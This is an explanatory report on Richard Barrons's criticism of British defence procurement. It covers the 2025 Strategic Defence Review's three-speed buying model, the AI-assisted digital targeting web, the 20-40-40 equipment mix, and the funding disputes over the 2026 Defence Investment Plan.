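# Richard Barrons on reforming British defence procurement

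## What Barrons says is wrong with the way Britain buys equipment

Defence procurement is the work of deciding what equipment the armed forces need, contracting for it and bringing it into service. In Britain the Ministry of Defence (MOD) does this work, and it spends nearly half of its budget on buying and supporting equipment. Parliamentary committees, auditors and retired officers have complained for decades that the MOD buys too slowly and wastes money. General Sir Richard Barrons is among the more persistent of these critics, and he had an unusual chance to act on his complaint when he helped write the Strategic Defence Review, the plan for the armed forces that the government published on 2 June 2025.

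Barrons is an artillery officer who joined the Army in 1977. From 2013 to 2016 he was one of the six chiefs at the top of the services, as head of Joint Forces Command, which ran capabilities that the Army, Navy and Air Force share. He now co-chairs Universal Defence & Security Solutions, a consultancy, and the Defence and Resilience Group of TheCityUK, the trade association of the City of London's financial firms. In 2024-25 he was one of three external reviewers, alongside Lord Robertson, a former defence secretary and NATO secretary-general, and the Russia specialist Fiona Hill. In evidence for the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *The relationship between the Government and the defence industry* (2026), he called himself "the military voice" of the three. In his present posts he sees procurement from the side of industry and investors. He also has an interest in how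 it is reformed, since a ministry that bought more often, from more firms and with private money would probably benefit both.

### How a traditional programme runs

A programme begins when officers in the Navy, Army, Air Force or Strategic Command write a requirement for equipment they will use, specifying details such as speed, range and payload. According to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *It is broke — and it's time to fix it* (2023), a panel under the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff then reviews the performance, cost, time and risk of major requirements. Companies compete to meet the specification, the MOD approves a business case, and its purchasing arm, Defence Equipment & Support (DE&S), signs and manages the contract. The contractor designs, tests and manufactures the equipment. The service declares "initial operating capability" when it has enough working equipment to begin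 using it, and "full operating capability" when it has all of it. Repair and support continue for decades, and Barrons puts them at two thirds of a programme's cost.

DE&S knew industry best but had little say at the start. Its head, Andy Start, told the committee in 2023 that his staff advised on requirements when the services asked, but had no formal part in setting them. The French procurement agency, by contrast, can refuse a specification.

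Most of the delay Barrons complains of comes before a contract is signed. He told the Lords committee that when the reviewers started work, they found that any MOD project worth more than £20 million took six and a half years to get from idea to contract. Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) gives the same figure as an average, so "any" is too strong. In an October 2025 answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), the minister Luke Pollard put the average time to contract at six years for major projects such as frigates and tanks, and three years for upgrades to sensors, weapons and communications. His figure for major projects is only six months below the review team's, but since both his averages are lower than theirs, they must have counted different projects or measured from different starting points.

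The New Medium Helicopter is an example of these delays. The government announced the programme in March 2021 and opened the competition almost three years later, in February 2024. Westminster Brief's *New Medium Helicopter Contract* records that in January 2026 a minister was still telling the Commons that a decision would come with a wider investment plan.

Delays continue after the contract is signed. The National Audit Office's *Improving the performance of major equipment contracts* (2021) cited an average forecast delay of more than two years in reaching full operating capability on the most significant programmes, and said other countries have similar trouble. This is partly because the services change their minds. Each change reopens the contract, and by then the MOD is bargaining with a supplier that has no rival. Alan Blackwell, a retired colonel who managed programmes at DE&S,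 told the Defence Committee that companies count on this, bidding low to win and recovering the money later through "change-requests".

DE&S gave the committee a more favourable record. Of its 44 largest programmes to enter service since 2017, 73% met their cost estimate and 52% met their schedule. DE&S sets these estimates at a level it expects to meet half the time, so the schedule figure is about what it would expect. But the count includes only equipment that had entered service, so it leaves out the worst cases.

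### The battleship every 30 years

Barrons gave the Lords committee a deliberate caricature of the system. The MOD, he said, "used to buy a battleship every 30 years" in a steady cycle. In his account, someone spent years, even decades, writing a specification. Industry read it, argued about it and competed for the contract. The winner built the equipment, found that it did not work, and built it again.

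Barrons objects to the waste, but more to the assumption behind it, that a buyer can know years ahead what he will want. That assumption was tolerable while ships and tanks changed slowly. Barrons argues that the technology that now matters most (sensors, cloud computing, artificial intelligence) comes from private companies and changes constantly, so a specification is out of date before anyone can compete for it. He says that in Ukraine, engineers alter equipment within hours or days of hearing from the people fighting with it. He also complains of "entryism", his term for the services' ability to buy equipment first and worry afterwards about how to pay for its upkeep (House of Commons Defence Committee, *One-off Session on the Defence Investment Plan*, 2026).

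Another problem is the fear of blame. Barrons told the Lords committee that the services need money for experiments, some of which will fail, but face a bureaucracy which wants to know "what every penny was spent on in advance, in triplicate". He said officials built these habits to limit waste and now treat every failure as waste. He would not excuse failure through incompetence. That is reasonable, but he did not give the committee a test for distinguishing incompetence from the normal failure of an experiment, which an official who has to sign for the money would want.

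In the same session, Lord Robertson explained how the paperwork grew. Every time something goes wrong and the National Audit Office writes a report, he said, the MOD adds another level of assurance, and together these levels produce the six-year gap. *Defence Committee's Report on UK Defence Procurement*, from the defence think tank RUSI, describes a similar pressure on officials. Those who expect criticism polish their documents and clear them with many stakeholders, while the danger of delivering late gets little attention. But the auditors were reporting real losses. By 2021 the Commons Public Accounts Committee had counted 21 years of expected delay across 13 programmes.

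### Ajax and the Type 45

Barrons's example of a programme bound to fail is Ajax, a family of tracked armoured vehicles for the Army. He told the Lords committee that the specification of an original vehicle went through 1,000 changes, that one version became six, and that the weight rose from 20 tonnes to 40.

The first two figures match the Defence Committee's 2023 report fairly well. That report, which drew on work by the National Audit Office and a review by the barrister Clive Sheldon, says the MOD took an existing vehicle, the ASCOD, and added about 1,200 requirements. Barrons's number is therefore, if anything, low, though requirements added to an existing design are not quite the same as changes made along the way. He is also right about the six variants, which were already in the contract for 589 vehicles that General Dynamics won in September 2014. The weight is Barrons's own figure,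 as the committee's case study doesn't give one.

Ajax supports the rest of his case less clearly. General Dynamics got a contract to develop the vehicle in 2010 and another to manufacture it in 2014, and the Army expected it in service in 2017. Most of the delay came after that. One cause was the specification, particularly a 40mm cannon that was very hard to fit to a vehicle designed around a different weapon. Another was haste. To save time, the MOD overlapped the demonstration and manufacturing stages by 40 months, which the committee called highly unusual. When the programme slipped anyway, the MOD kept the July 2020 date for initial capability but cut the number of vehicles required from 45 to 27. It missed that date too. In March 2023 the government moved the date to the second half of 2025, with the full fleet to follow in 2028 or 2029.

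Ajax also injured people. In April 2018 the MOD's scientists warned DE&S that trials might be unsafe. DE&S did not order a complete stop until June 2021, and by that December the MOD had identified 310 people whom the vehicles had exposed to noise and vibration. The Army medically discharged four of them. Sheldon found that reports to ministers put a positive spin on progress and left out dissenting views. This is evidence against reducing assurance, since the scientists' check was the one that worked and managers were slow to act on it. But Robertson could fairly reply that the MOD had many layers of assurance, which passed optimistic reports upwards for years.

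Barrons also objects to buying "exquisite" platforms, meaning very capable ships, aircraft or vehicles that are so complex and expensive that the services can afford only a few. He told the Commons committee in July 2026 that the Type 45 destroyer is "probably the last of its kind". He described a ship costing a little over £1 billion, with a very impressive radar and a magazine of around 40 missiles. He argued that the Navy should replace what the ship contributes to air defence rather than buy another like it, using a mix that includes a crewed vessel but puts most of the radars and missiles on uncrewed ones. The older approach puts so much money and capability in one hull that a single hit could put all of it out of action.

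The 30 years in the metaphor is close to the time the Type 26 frigate is taking. The project began in 1994 as the Future Surface Combatant. BAE Systems cut the first steel in 2017, and by 2022 the MOD expected the first ship to be operational in October 2028, 34 years after the project began.

### An old complaint, widely shared

Barrons was criticising defence policy before he left the Army, but procurement was at first a small part of his criticism. In April 2016 he sent the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, a private ten-page memo, which the Financial Times (2016) obtained that September. He mainly argued that cuts had left Britain unable to defend itself against a serious attack. The Japan Times (2016) quoted him as saying that basic capability had been "withered by design". On equipment, the Financial Times summarised him as saying that Whitehall was trimming budgets while delivering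 costly and "increasingly redundant" big projects. International Business Times' *British armed forces 'ill-prepared' for attack on UK, says retired commander* reports that he accused Whitehall of "preserving the shop window" with items such as aircraft carriers. MOD officials answered that he had backed the last defence review.

Around the same time, he was using the phrase "Warfare in the Information Age" to argue that more money would be little use unless it was spent on the right things, and that the state should draw on private-sector skills. RUSI's *Warfare in the Information Age*, a sympathetic comment, noted that the newspaper interview in which he made this case was light on detail. In November 2017, in evidence for the House of Commons Defence Committee's *National Security Capability Review* (2017), he said that all three services were falling behind their peers' rate of innovation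 and that the MOD had hardly listened to industry outside the established defence firms. He thought the solution was to transform defence through innovation. Most of his evidence that day, though, was about a budget shortfall of £2 billion a year, and it was a fellow witness, Admiral Sir George Zambellas, who pressed the committee on artificial intelligence.

In written evidence to the Defence Committee's inquiry in 2023, Barrons wrote that the exquisite can be "the enemy of the certainly good enough, soon enough". He asked for realistic requirements, more off-the-shelf hardware and software, and designs that fit a budget and an export market.

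Many others were saying the same. In November 2021 General Sir Nick Carter, then about to retire as head of the armed forces, told MPs that the MOD could not keep up with technology by specifying a requirement at great length and then "throwing it over the fence" for a competition, Ripley reported in *UK defence procurement system cannot keep pace with technological change*. The Public Accounts Committee had just called the system "broken" in UK Parliament's *Improving the performance of major defence equipment contracts*, which looked back on 35 years of procurement reviews. The Defence Committee also called it "broken" in 2023 and made 22 recommendations.

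One of those was to make spiral development the default. This means fielding a usable first version early and improving it in steps, rather than waiting until the full specification is ready, as the traditional method does. The committee also wanted the MOD to adopt some of its own wartime practices. During the Falklands war, the MOD and industry fitted an airborne early-warning radar to a Sea King helicopter in 13 weeks. By 2023 the modern equivalent, Crowsnest, had taken more than seven years and £400 million and was still not operational.

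The government then announced reforms. From April 2024 a new "Integrated Procurement Model" brought in scientists, export specialists and industry to challenge a proposal before approval. According to the UK government's *Widespread reforms to transform delivery of kit to UK's armed forces* (2024), the services would receive equipment at 60-80% of its full potential and improve it in use. Start told MPs in 2025 that the model was "working", according to the UK Defence Journal, and gave minehunting and drone projects as examples. He was reporting on his own organisation. In October 2024, before the reviewers had finished, the new Labour government had also started to recruit a National Armaments Director to take charge of procurement, according to Shephard Media's *UK makes big moves to fix "broken" defence procurement system*.

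Barrons shares most of this diagnosis with others and differs mainly in taking it further. The 2024 model still has an end point, because a product arrives at 60-80% and is then improved to 100%. Barrons wants armed forces that "never really finish", with operators and engineers developing equipment side by side, above all the network of sensors and weapons that the review calls a digital targeting web. He wants private capital to pay for part of the change. He exempts nuclear submarines, which he thinks the MOD will go on buying much as it does now. For other equipment, his approach removes the fixed specification that companies compete to meet and auditors check against. He acknowledged to the Lords committee that this makes some people uncomfortable, and he asked, but did not answer, how the MOD would "inject competition" into such an arrangement.

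## What the 2025 review proposed

Keir Starmer's government commissioned the Strategic Defence Review in July 2024, within two weeks of the general election, and for the first time put outsiders in charge of such a review. Lord Robertson, Barrons and Fiona Hill led the review with a team of six under them, including Grace Cassy, a technology expert, and Sir Jeremy Quin, a former Conservative procurement minister, who looked at how the MOD buys. According to the UK Government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), 1,700 individuals and organisations sent in more than 8,000 responses. Robertson told peers that the team had to use artificial intelligence to sift them. More than 150 experts then challenged the proposals in panels, and the reviewers delivered their final text on 10 March 2025.

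Ministers had fixed the defence budget at 2.5% of GDP from April 2027 and 3% in the next Parliament, if the economy allowed. Barrons says the earlier, tighter profile that ministers replaced in early 2025 would have meant "enormous cuts". He also says the terms of reference left no room to argue for more money sooner, so he objects when people call the review team independent. "We were never independent," he told the House of Commons Defence Committee in July 2026. He said the team worked for the Prime Minister and the Defence Secretary, and that the right word was "external".

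Robertson thinks the closeness helped, because an independent report would have been shelved. Others thought it the worst of both worlds. In the session published as the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Strategic Defence Review* (2025), the chair quoted a critic, Dr Dear, who guessed that the arrangement had stopped the reviewers from going as far as they wanted. Barrons said in the same session that the team was "not seen off on anything that truly mattered to us".

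Barrons also said the ideas belonged to the MOD and the armed forces as much as to the reviewers, which limits how much of the review can be credited to him. The Chancellor had announced its main procurement measures in the Spring Statement of March 2025, more than two months before the review was published. The reviewers handed over their text that same month, so it is hard to tell who thought of the measures first.

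### Three speeds of buying

The main proposal in the review's chapter on innovation and industry is segmented procurement, which gives each of three kinds of purchase its own process and time limit.

The slowest tier is for "major modular platforms" such as ships, tanks and aircraft. The review proposed that the MOD sign contracts for these within two years, down from about six. Modular platforms have parts that engineers can replace separately. The Type 26 frigate, for example, has a mission bay, a space across the full width of the ship that the Navy can refit for different jobs.

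The middle tier covers upgrades to equipment such as sensors, communications and weapons, with a deadline of one year instead of three. It depends on the first tier. If a ship can take new equipment easily, the MOD can order the ship without deciding everything it will ever carry. Being able to add equipment later probably does more than the shorter deadlines to address Barrons's complaint that buyers must guess their needs years ahead.

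The third tier, "rapid commercial exploitation", has a limit of three months. Naval Technology lists software, AI and off-the-shelf drones as examples. In this tier, the MOD would give companies a problem to solve instead of a specification to meet, and accept a product that was good enough. The reviewers also wanted more "evergreen" contracts, which renew automatically.

Barrons sorts equipment a little differently from the review. In his evidence to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, he put submarines, ships and the next fighter jet in the slow group, cheap drones and shells in the fast one, and helicopters and armoured vehicles in the middle. Under the review's scheme, new helicopters and armoured vehicles are major platforms. A programme like Ajax would therefore have two years to reach contract under the review's scheme, but one year under Barrons's.

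A hypothetical example shows why the third tier exists. Suppose engineers replace a drone design every three months. The reviewers found that projects above £20 million took an average of six and a half years to reach contract, so 26 generations of drone would pass before the MOD signed anything. A three-month process would cut that to one. The example somewhat overstates the reform's benefit, because many drone purchases are below £20 million. Signing quickly is also not enough if the contract then fixes the design for two years, because the troops would be eight generations behind by the end of it. The supplier therefore has to be free to change the product during the contract.

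All these targets measure the time to a contract, not when troops receive equipment. The UK Government's *Defence Industrial Strategy 2025* (2025) promises to cut the time it takes to get projects "on contract". For the two slower tiers, the review's diagram gives the target as time to "first contract", which is looser still. Most of the delay to Ajax came after General Dynamics had signed its contracts, so the MOD could have met a two-year target and still received the vehicles years late. The review's diagram and text set different targets for the fast tier. The diagram has "delivered in three-monthly cycles", while the text has only contracts within three months.

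The reviewers also did not define when the clock starts, and neither had ministers, as WiredGov's *tech2035* noted after the Spring Statement. Officials could spend four years on studies, start the clock, and then sign within two years.

### A protected budget and one person in charge

The reviewers recommended that the MOD spend at least 10% of its equipment procurement budget on novel technologies each year, and protect the money for the fast tier. Without that protection, large programmes tend to take money from smaller ones, as when a frigate runs over budget and uses up the funds for a drone project. The reviewers did not define "novel", so officials have some room to relabel what they already buy. They also gave no cash figure. If the base were the £11 billion a year that the government has set aside for front-line equipment, 10% would be about £1.1 billion.

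The reserve is also meant to attract investors. Cassy made this argument in her article for Chatham House, writing that "capital follows contracts". A company that makes purely military technology has only the government as a customer and needs revenue to keep raising money, while one that makes dual-use technology can also sell to civilian buyers. She thought the two years after the review would decide whether investors believed in a British defence market.

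A new body, UK Defence Innovation, would do much of the fast buying, with a protected budget of at least £400 million a year. Its staff would look for commercial products that the forces could use, act as a start-up's first customer where that would help create a market, and pass promising companies on to procurement teams in the same organisation. This handover is important because small firms often get money for a trial and then no order. The reviewers put early scientific research in a separate organisation, built from the MOD's existing laboratories, arguing that funding university science and buying from companies need different skills and contacts.

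Both bodies would answer to the National Armaments Director. The reviewers did not invent the post, but they assigned it a large part of their plan. The director is one of the four most senior figures in the reorganised MOD and is responsible for innovation, procurement, support, infrastructure and digital systems. Barrons told MPs in 2026 that the reviewers combined these responsibilities so that whoever buys equipment must also plan for the cost of keeping it running.

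The reviewers also proposed that the MOD pool funds and specialists by type of technology, instead of leaving each service to run its own programmes. The director could move money within a pool during the year. Officials in charge of these pools and of major platforms would stay in post for at least five years. The director's performance measures would cover productivity in both the department and its supply chain. In evidence to the UK Parliament in 2026, the director's group described that supply chain as "a military capability", because forces without one would soon run out of equipment in a war.

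Barrons told MPs in June 2025 that the partnership with industry was at least half of what the team had recommended. He named two habits that could wreck it: fear of spending public money, which had produced so many controls that "almost nothing ever happens", and the belief that everyone above the rank of lance corporal must agree before anyone acts. A single director with a budget is a sensible answer to the need for everyone's agreement, but does less about the fear of spending, since the director still has to account for the money to the Treasury and to auditors.

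### The digital targeting web

The reviewers' most ambitious single purchase is the digital targeting web, a network meant to let any of the services use any other's information and weapons. Barrons prefers the term "digital kill web", although he also regrets that "targeting" makes it sound too narrow, since commanders would use the same network to move, supply and train their forces. From his evidence in 2026, it works roughly like this:

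1. Sensors collect information. Barrons includes satellites, aircraft, ships, vehicles, mobile phones and existing databases.
2. The sensors send their data to a shared store in a secure cloud, where all the services can reach it.
3. AI software sorts the data, which arrives too fast and in too large a volume for people to manage. It identifies possible targets, ranks them, and matches each to a suitable weapon.
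4. People supervise the software and use its results to make decisions.
5. A weapon from any service attacks the target. This could be a missile or a drone, or a cyber-attack.

In the review's example, a sensor on a ship or in space finds a target, and an F-35 aircraft, a drone or a cyber operation then disables it. The reviewers wanted a minimum working version of the secure cloud in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. The government promised more than £1 billion for it.

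According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *The UK Strategic Defence Review (SDR), cyber and British warfare*, Britain's concepts look like a rediscovery of the "Revolution in Military Affairs", the thesis, popular in the 1990s, that sensors, computers and precision weapons would transform war. Barrons's evidence that the idea now works is the American campaign against Iran, where he says such a network let US forces hit 1,000 targets a day. That figure measures speed, not whether they were the right targets. The pace also makes the fourth step harder than it looks, because it means hitting a target every 86 seconds, around the clock. Many people can share the work, but Barrons has not said whether a person would approve each strike or only supervise the system. He told the Lords committee that some developers are working on a second AI to audit the first for compliance with British law and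 values.

Barrons's objection to fixed specifications applies fully to this network. The MOD cannot write a specification for it and hold a competition, because the network changes every day and rival powers set the pace. "You could not write that down today and specify it," he told the peers. The people who will fight with the network have to develop it alongside the engineers. In July 2026 he told MPs that people were still arguing about how to divide the spending on the web between sensors, weapons, data and AI. The government's investment plan did not give a split, and Barrons thought that was probably a good thing. If officials were sure now, he said, "they would be wrong". He would begin by connecting the sensors, weapons and data centres that Britain and its allies already have.

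This is persuasive about the software, but it fits poorly with the 2027 deadline, because without some description of what the web must do by then, the MOD could declare almost any network a success. The reviewers did want some things fixed in advance, namely common technical standards, from the hardware ports on drones to the protocols for communications and AI, under the authority of the MOD's chief information officer. With standard connections, the MOD could in principle replace one company's software with another's and keep the rest of the system. That would partly answer Barrons's question about how to keep competition in a close partnership.

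### Drones, tanks and the 20-40-40 mix

For the Army, the reviewers proposed a "20-40-40" mix of equipment for the network to connect. Crewed platforms such as tanks would make up 20%. They would control another 40% of reusable systems, such as drones that survive repeated missions, which Barrons calls "attritable" because the Army can accept losing some. The last 40% would be consumables, meaning shells, rockets, missiles and one-way drones. The reviewers did not state what the percentages measure. They can hardly be counts, since an army fires thousands of shells for every tank it owns, and 20-40-40 is best understood as a direction for spending and organisation.

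Barrons credits the mix to the head of the Army and fits it into a wider "high-low" pattern across the services. The high end consists of cruise and ballistic missiles, which are expensive and slow to make, and the low end consists of weapons that industry can mass-produce. He includes in the low end even a drone that flies 2,000 kilometres and uses AI to find its target in the last mile. He argues that forces need both, and that they still need some crewed vehicles because a drone is useful only in combination with other equipment.

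Barrons is enthusiastic about new technology but more cautious about drones. He told MPs in June 2025 that Britain and NATO would not fight the way Ukraine has to. He expects defences to catch up with drones, as they did with roadside bombs and as anti-tank missiles did with tanks, and thinks counter-drone technology will "reset the balance". Drones would still be vital after that, but an army that had stockpiled them would be left with many obsolete ones.

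Taskforce Kindred, the MOD team that turns about £3.5 billion a year of British support for Ukraine into equipment, can order thousands of drones because Ukrainian soldiers use them up. NATO's purpose is to deter a war, so its members' drones would mostly sit in storage. Barrons would have Britain keep front-line stocks, continue developing prototypes, and ensure that factories could produce the latest design quickly in a crisis.

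Jesse Norman, a Conservative member of the Commons committee, worried that this could become an excuse for delay. He argued that industry could build drones now and reprogram them later. His argument is reasonable, at least where software becomes outdated faster than the airframe. Barrons's approach also depends on factories that have little work in peacetime. When discussing munitions, he conceded to the peers that British orders alone would probably not repay the cost of a new factory, and that several allies would have to commit to buying from it.

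### How to tell whether it has worked

The think tank RUSI has criticised the review for a lack of firm targets. The criticism is reasonable for the military goals but not for the procurement chapter, which contains many numbers and dates. The best-known military goal is that the Army should become ten times more lethal, "measured against a conventional armoured brigade model".

When an MP asked what this meant, Barrons gave the example of an infantry company of about 100 people. In ten years, he said, it would see further and call on far more firepower, both its own and other units'. It should be able to destroy ten times as much of the enemy in a given time as it can today. He did not want to be "over-scientific" about the goal, which he described as more an attitude to technology than an equation, and said "we will know it when we see it". He added that the head of the Army regarded it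 as a stretch target.

This is a reasonable way to motivate officers but a poor basis for holding a ministry to account. A company and a brigade are different baselines, and the result would depend heavily on which enemy the Army imagined fighting. Barrons and his fellow reviewers had recommended that the MOD establish and track a measure of lethality, so he was playing down a number they had asked for.

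He was more definite when Mike Martin, another committee member, asked how Parliament should monitor delivery. Two of Barrons's three tests were whether the forces visibly put NATO first in their training, appointments and tasks, and whether the MOD had reorganised itself, which he thought would be obvious within a few months. Neither of these would show directly whether the MOD was buying faster.

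The remaining test was whether the investment plan funded the review's priorities. If it did not, Barrons said, some other exercise inside the MOD would have "neutered" the review. UK Defence Journal's *strategic defence review key challenges highlighted* records him telling the same committee, before the review's publication, that every review in his working life had failed, generally within two years, because of the gap between ambition and resources.

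## The delayed investment plan and the warnings about Russia and China

The government accepted all 62 of the review's recommendations in June 2025, but left most of the funding to a second document, the Defence Investment Plan, due that autumn. It published the plan on 30 June 2026. A week later, Barrons told the House of Commons Defence Committee that this had been a "lost year", in which almost nothing that cost money happened unless the Ministry of Defence (MOD) had already programmed it. The record mostly supports this. The MOD launched Atlantic Bastion, a scheme to hunt Russian submarines with crewed and uncrewed vessels, in December 2025, but the extra £1.5 billion for it came only with the MOD's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026).

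The National Armaments Director was also appointed late. In June 2025, eight months after recruitment began, Robertson told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the government had narrowed the candidates to two or three, and it appointed Rupert Pearce that October. Barrons said people in the MOD could "hide behind" the lack of a director and a plan. That explanation fits the first four months better than the rest of the year, because the government appointed Pearce more than eight months before the plan came out.

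The larger cause of the delay was money. By August 2025, according to Barrons, officials had rechecked the figures, added new commitments and brought some purchases forward, and found they were far short of funds. They could ask for more money or scale back the review, and he says they "went round that circle three times a week" until the plan appeared. He was not part of those discussions, because ministers had ended the reviewers' job when they handed in their text. Early in 2026 the MOD invited the three reviewers to a briefing because it thought it was close to settling the plan, but it was not. By April Robertson was publicly accusing the Treasury of "vandalism" of the armed forces, and the Prime Minister told the Commons he disagreed, as City AM's *Starmer hits back at defence spending attacks* reports.

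On 1 June 2026 John Healey, the defence secretary, told the Commons that Starmer was determined to publish the investment plan before the NATO summit in July. Nine days later an MP quoted this back and asked "which NATO summit and which Prime Minister?", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Luke Pollard, answering for the MOD, repeated the promise. Healey resigned the next day, 11 June. He wanted defence spending to reach 3% of GDP by 2030 and said the Treasury's offer would take it only to 2.68%, according to Lawless's *Britain sets out a plan for future defense* (2026). In his letter to Starmer, he said the plan "falls well short of what is required", as quoted in Shephard Media's *Delays, departures and drama cloud UK defence programmes ahead of absent DIP* (2026). Starmer appointed Dan Jarvis to replace him within hours, and Jarvis published the plan 19 days later.

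Healey's resignation is better evidence of what caused the delay than anything Barrons has said, because Healey had seen the figures and had spent a year defending the government's position on them.

### What the plan pays for

The plan covers £298 billion of defence spending over the four financial years to March 2030, including £15 billion more than the government had agreed in its 2025 Spending Review. These are some of the main lines for equipment and technology:

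| Area | Four-year spending |
|---|---|
| Nuclear submarines, warheads and infrastructure | £63.6 billion |
| Air, including £8.6 billion for a new fighter with Italy and Japan | £27.8 billion |
| Land | £19.2 billion |
| Maritime | £18.0 billion |
| Weapons and munitions | £11.1 billion |
| Digital backbone and digital targeting web | £7.5 billion |
| Autonomous systems (spread across other lines) | over £5 billion |
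| UK Defence Innovation | £1.6 billion |

The £7.5 billion pays for both the digital targeting web, which gets £1.8 billion, and the "digital backbone", the general networks and data services underneath it. The MP Mike Martin described the full £7.5 billion as money for the web, and Barrons answered on that basis. The £17 billion or more that the MOD plans to spend between 2030 and 2035 is also for both.

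Martin's complaint that the spending comes too late still holds after the correction. On these figures, the MOD would spend about £1.9 billion a year on the two together before 2030 and at least £3.4 billion a year afterwards. In an interview a year after the review, Barrons told Forces News (*Strategic Defence Review hailed as transformative*) that he thought the people working on the web believed they were about halfway to its first stage. He said they would need more money sooner to go faster.

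"Drones" is also a loose description of the £5 billion. At least £1.3 billion of it is for a new fleet in which uncrewed ships and submarines work with crewed warships, and another £1.1 billion is for minehunting. The Prime Minister's Office's *£15 billion new funding boost to transform Armed Forces* (2026) lists £650 million for cheap, expendable systems such as small drones and ground vehicles. These purchases best fit Barrons's case for buying in short cycles, and they make up about an eighth of the £5 billion.

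Barrons still called the plan "way better" than earlier equipment plans because it kept to the review's direction. The MOD will now start work on a new capability only when its most senior official judges it affordable within the whole budget, a direct response to the "entryism" he complains of. It has also left some money after 2030 unallocated because it expects to buy technology that hasn't been invented yet. Barrons objects to fixed specifications on similar grounds.

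It also makes the plan hard to check. Tanmanjeet Singh Dhesi, who chairs the Commons committee, complained that the plan had no full ten-year spending profile and did not separate the costs of buying and supporting equipment. Barrons replied that the real plan was an enormous classified spreadsheet, which the government was never going to publish. But Dhesi was asking only for the headline detail that earlier equipment plans had given every year. Without it, MPs can't properly apply Barrons's test of whether the plan funds the review.

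### The disputed gap

Barrons has given different figures for the shortfall. On 7 July 2026 he told MPs that it was, "let's say", £24 billion over four years, the difference between what the recommendations required and what the government wanted to find. Later in the same session he spoke of needing £28 billion and getting half of it. A week later, he told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee to suppose that the gap was "still £15 billion".

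These figures do not fit together. If the MOD got £15 billion, it is £9 billion short of a £24 billion need, or £13 billion short of a £28 billion one. His last figure is closest to fitting if the need was £28 billion and only new cash counts towards it, which leaves a gap of about £16 billion. He was speaking in round numbers from outside the department, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any one of them.

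The Treasury does not accept the largest figure, £28 billion. Lucy Rigby, its Chief Secretary, told MPs on 8 July that it was "not something that we recognise" and that, as she understood it, nobody had formally asked for the money. The Treasury Committee's chair told her it was "not credible" to deny that a gap had existed, according to UK Defence Journal's *Treasury minister declines to confirm DIP gap*. Pollard was more careful, saying in evidence published by UK Parliament that he did "not recognise those precise figures". The ministers may be right about the number and the formal request. But MOD planners could have needed money that nobody formally requested, and Healey's resignation is difficult to explain if there was no gap.

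The £15 billion is not all new money either. Robertson told MPs that "maybe £11 billion" of it was, which is close to the Treasury's figure of £11.6 billion in new cash. The rest comes partly from rationalising the MOD's estate and reprioritising the department's spending, according to UK Defence Journal's *Treasury sets out how defence boost is to be funded*. When the government published the plan, it had identified sources for only £10.3 billion of the £15 billion. It left the other £4.7 billion to the 2026 Budget, and so to Starmer's successor, as AJ Bell's *UK Defence secretary faces questions on funding gap left to Burnham* explains. Powell, an academic at the University of Portsmouth, notes that the settlement also relies on the MOD finding about £11 billion in efficiency savings by 2030. These savings are separate from the new cash.

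The IFS's *Initial response to the Defence Investment Plan* (2026) puts the increase at an average of £3.8 billion a year, or about 0.1% of GDP more than previous plans. That figure makes Barrons's complaint that the plan does "not do enough quick enough" easier to defend than any figure he gives himself.

Barrons was more specific about the Army. He told Forces News that it had money for roughly "the first 20%" of its planned 20-40-40 mix of crewed, reusable and single-use systems, and needed "maybe half a billion pounds a year" more to move faster. That would total £2 billion over the four years and add about a tenth to the plan's spending on land equipment. In his foreword to the plan, Jarvis promises £1.6 billion of new investment in Army drones and in ASGARD, the Army's project to find and strike targets faster. That is about £400 million a year, not far below what Barrons wanted, but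 the MOD does not show how much of it the Army was already expecting.

### The firms that could not wait

Barrons says the delay did lasting damage to small companies, and he told the peers that last year was "a disaster" for many of them. They expected orders because the review called for the sort of thing they made, but then found that a sale might be four years away. Some closed, he says, while others raised money in America or moved towards Germany and Poland, which have larger budgets. The MOD will therefore have to import some of the technology when it eventually wants it.

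The one example he gives does not support this. He told both committees that Reaction Engines, which worked on engines for hypersonic flight, was among the companies that went out of business. But it failed in late 2024, when the reviewers were still working on their first draft, so it could not have been waiting for orders under the review or for an investment plan due a year later. At most, its failure is an example of an older problem with funding technology companies in Britain.

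Without that example, the claim rests mainly on what he and Robertson say they have seen and heard. Robertson told MPs that some companies "will have gone bust", which sounds more like an inference than a report. Neither gave a number. The account is still believable, because a company with one likely customer and no revenue cannot wait four years. The MOD also admits in the plan that its spending with small and medium-sized firms has been declining, and has promised to increase it by 50% by 2028. Nobody has shown how much of the damage came from this delay.

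Barrons's first remedy is to pay for trials. The services have set up task forces to try out new equipment quickly, but he says they have relied on companies to cover the cost without a guaranteed sale, and have now "exhausted industry's capacity and enthusiasm". This seems his most straightforward proposal, since a trial costs much less than a fleet and paying for it would keep a firm going while the MOD decides.

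He also wants fewer forms. He said that large contractors such as BAE Systems have staff who are expert in the MOD's paperwork, while small firms do not. The chair of the Lords committee replied that her members had heard of a 6,000-page application form.

Barrons's last remedy is for the state to fund companies early. His example is Helsing, a German defence company now worth billions of euros, which he said the German government had "fuelled up" with €200 million. He gave no source and did not explain whether he meant a grant, an investment or an order. An order would support his argument that firms grow when governments buy from them, while a grant or investment would mean officials choosing which start-ups to fund before anyone knows whether their products work. Until the payment is documented, the example is weak evidence for either policy.

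The size of the payment would also be a problem, because it would give a single company roughly two fifths of UK Defence Innovation's annual budget. The British state has been more cautious so far. The National Wealth Fund's first defence investment was £25 million, in the engineering firm Rowden.

Robertson raised a difficulty that Barrons did not address. Robertson told the peers that because the threat is close, the MOD will inevitably have to buy what is already available "rather than promoting the local industry and the SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). He gave missiles as an example. If the MOD buys faster because of the threat, as Barrons urges, its first orders may therefore go to established foreign suppliers rather than British start-ups.

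### Russia's date and China's technology

Barrons argues for urgency because Britain "does not own the clock". He thinks Russia will decide when the danger comes, probably after some outcome in Ukraine, and that this could be in 2030 or sooner. The review's programme would bring the armed forces to what he calls a minimal state of readiness in about 2035. He wants the government to plan backwards from the date of the threat, even if that means taking money from other public spending. When an MP asked him which of the 62 recommendations mattered least, he would not name one. He said the forces had nothing left to give up and suggested taking money from welfare instead.

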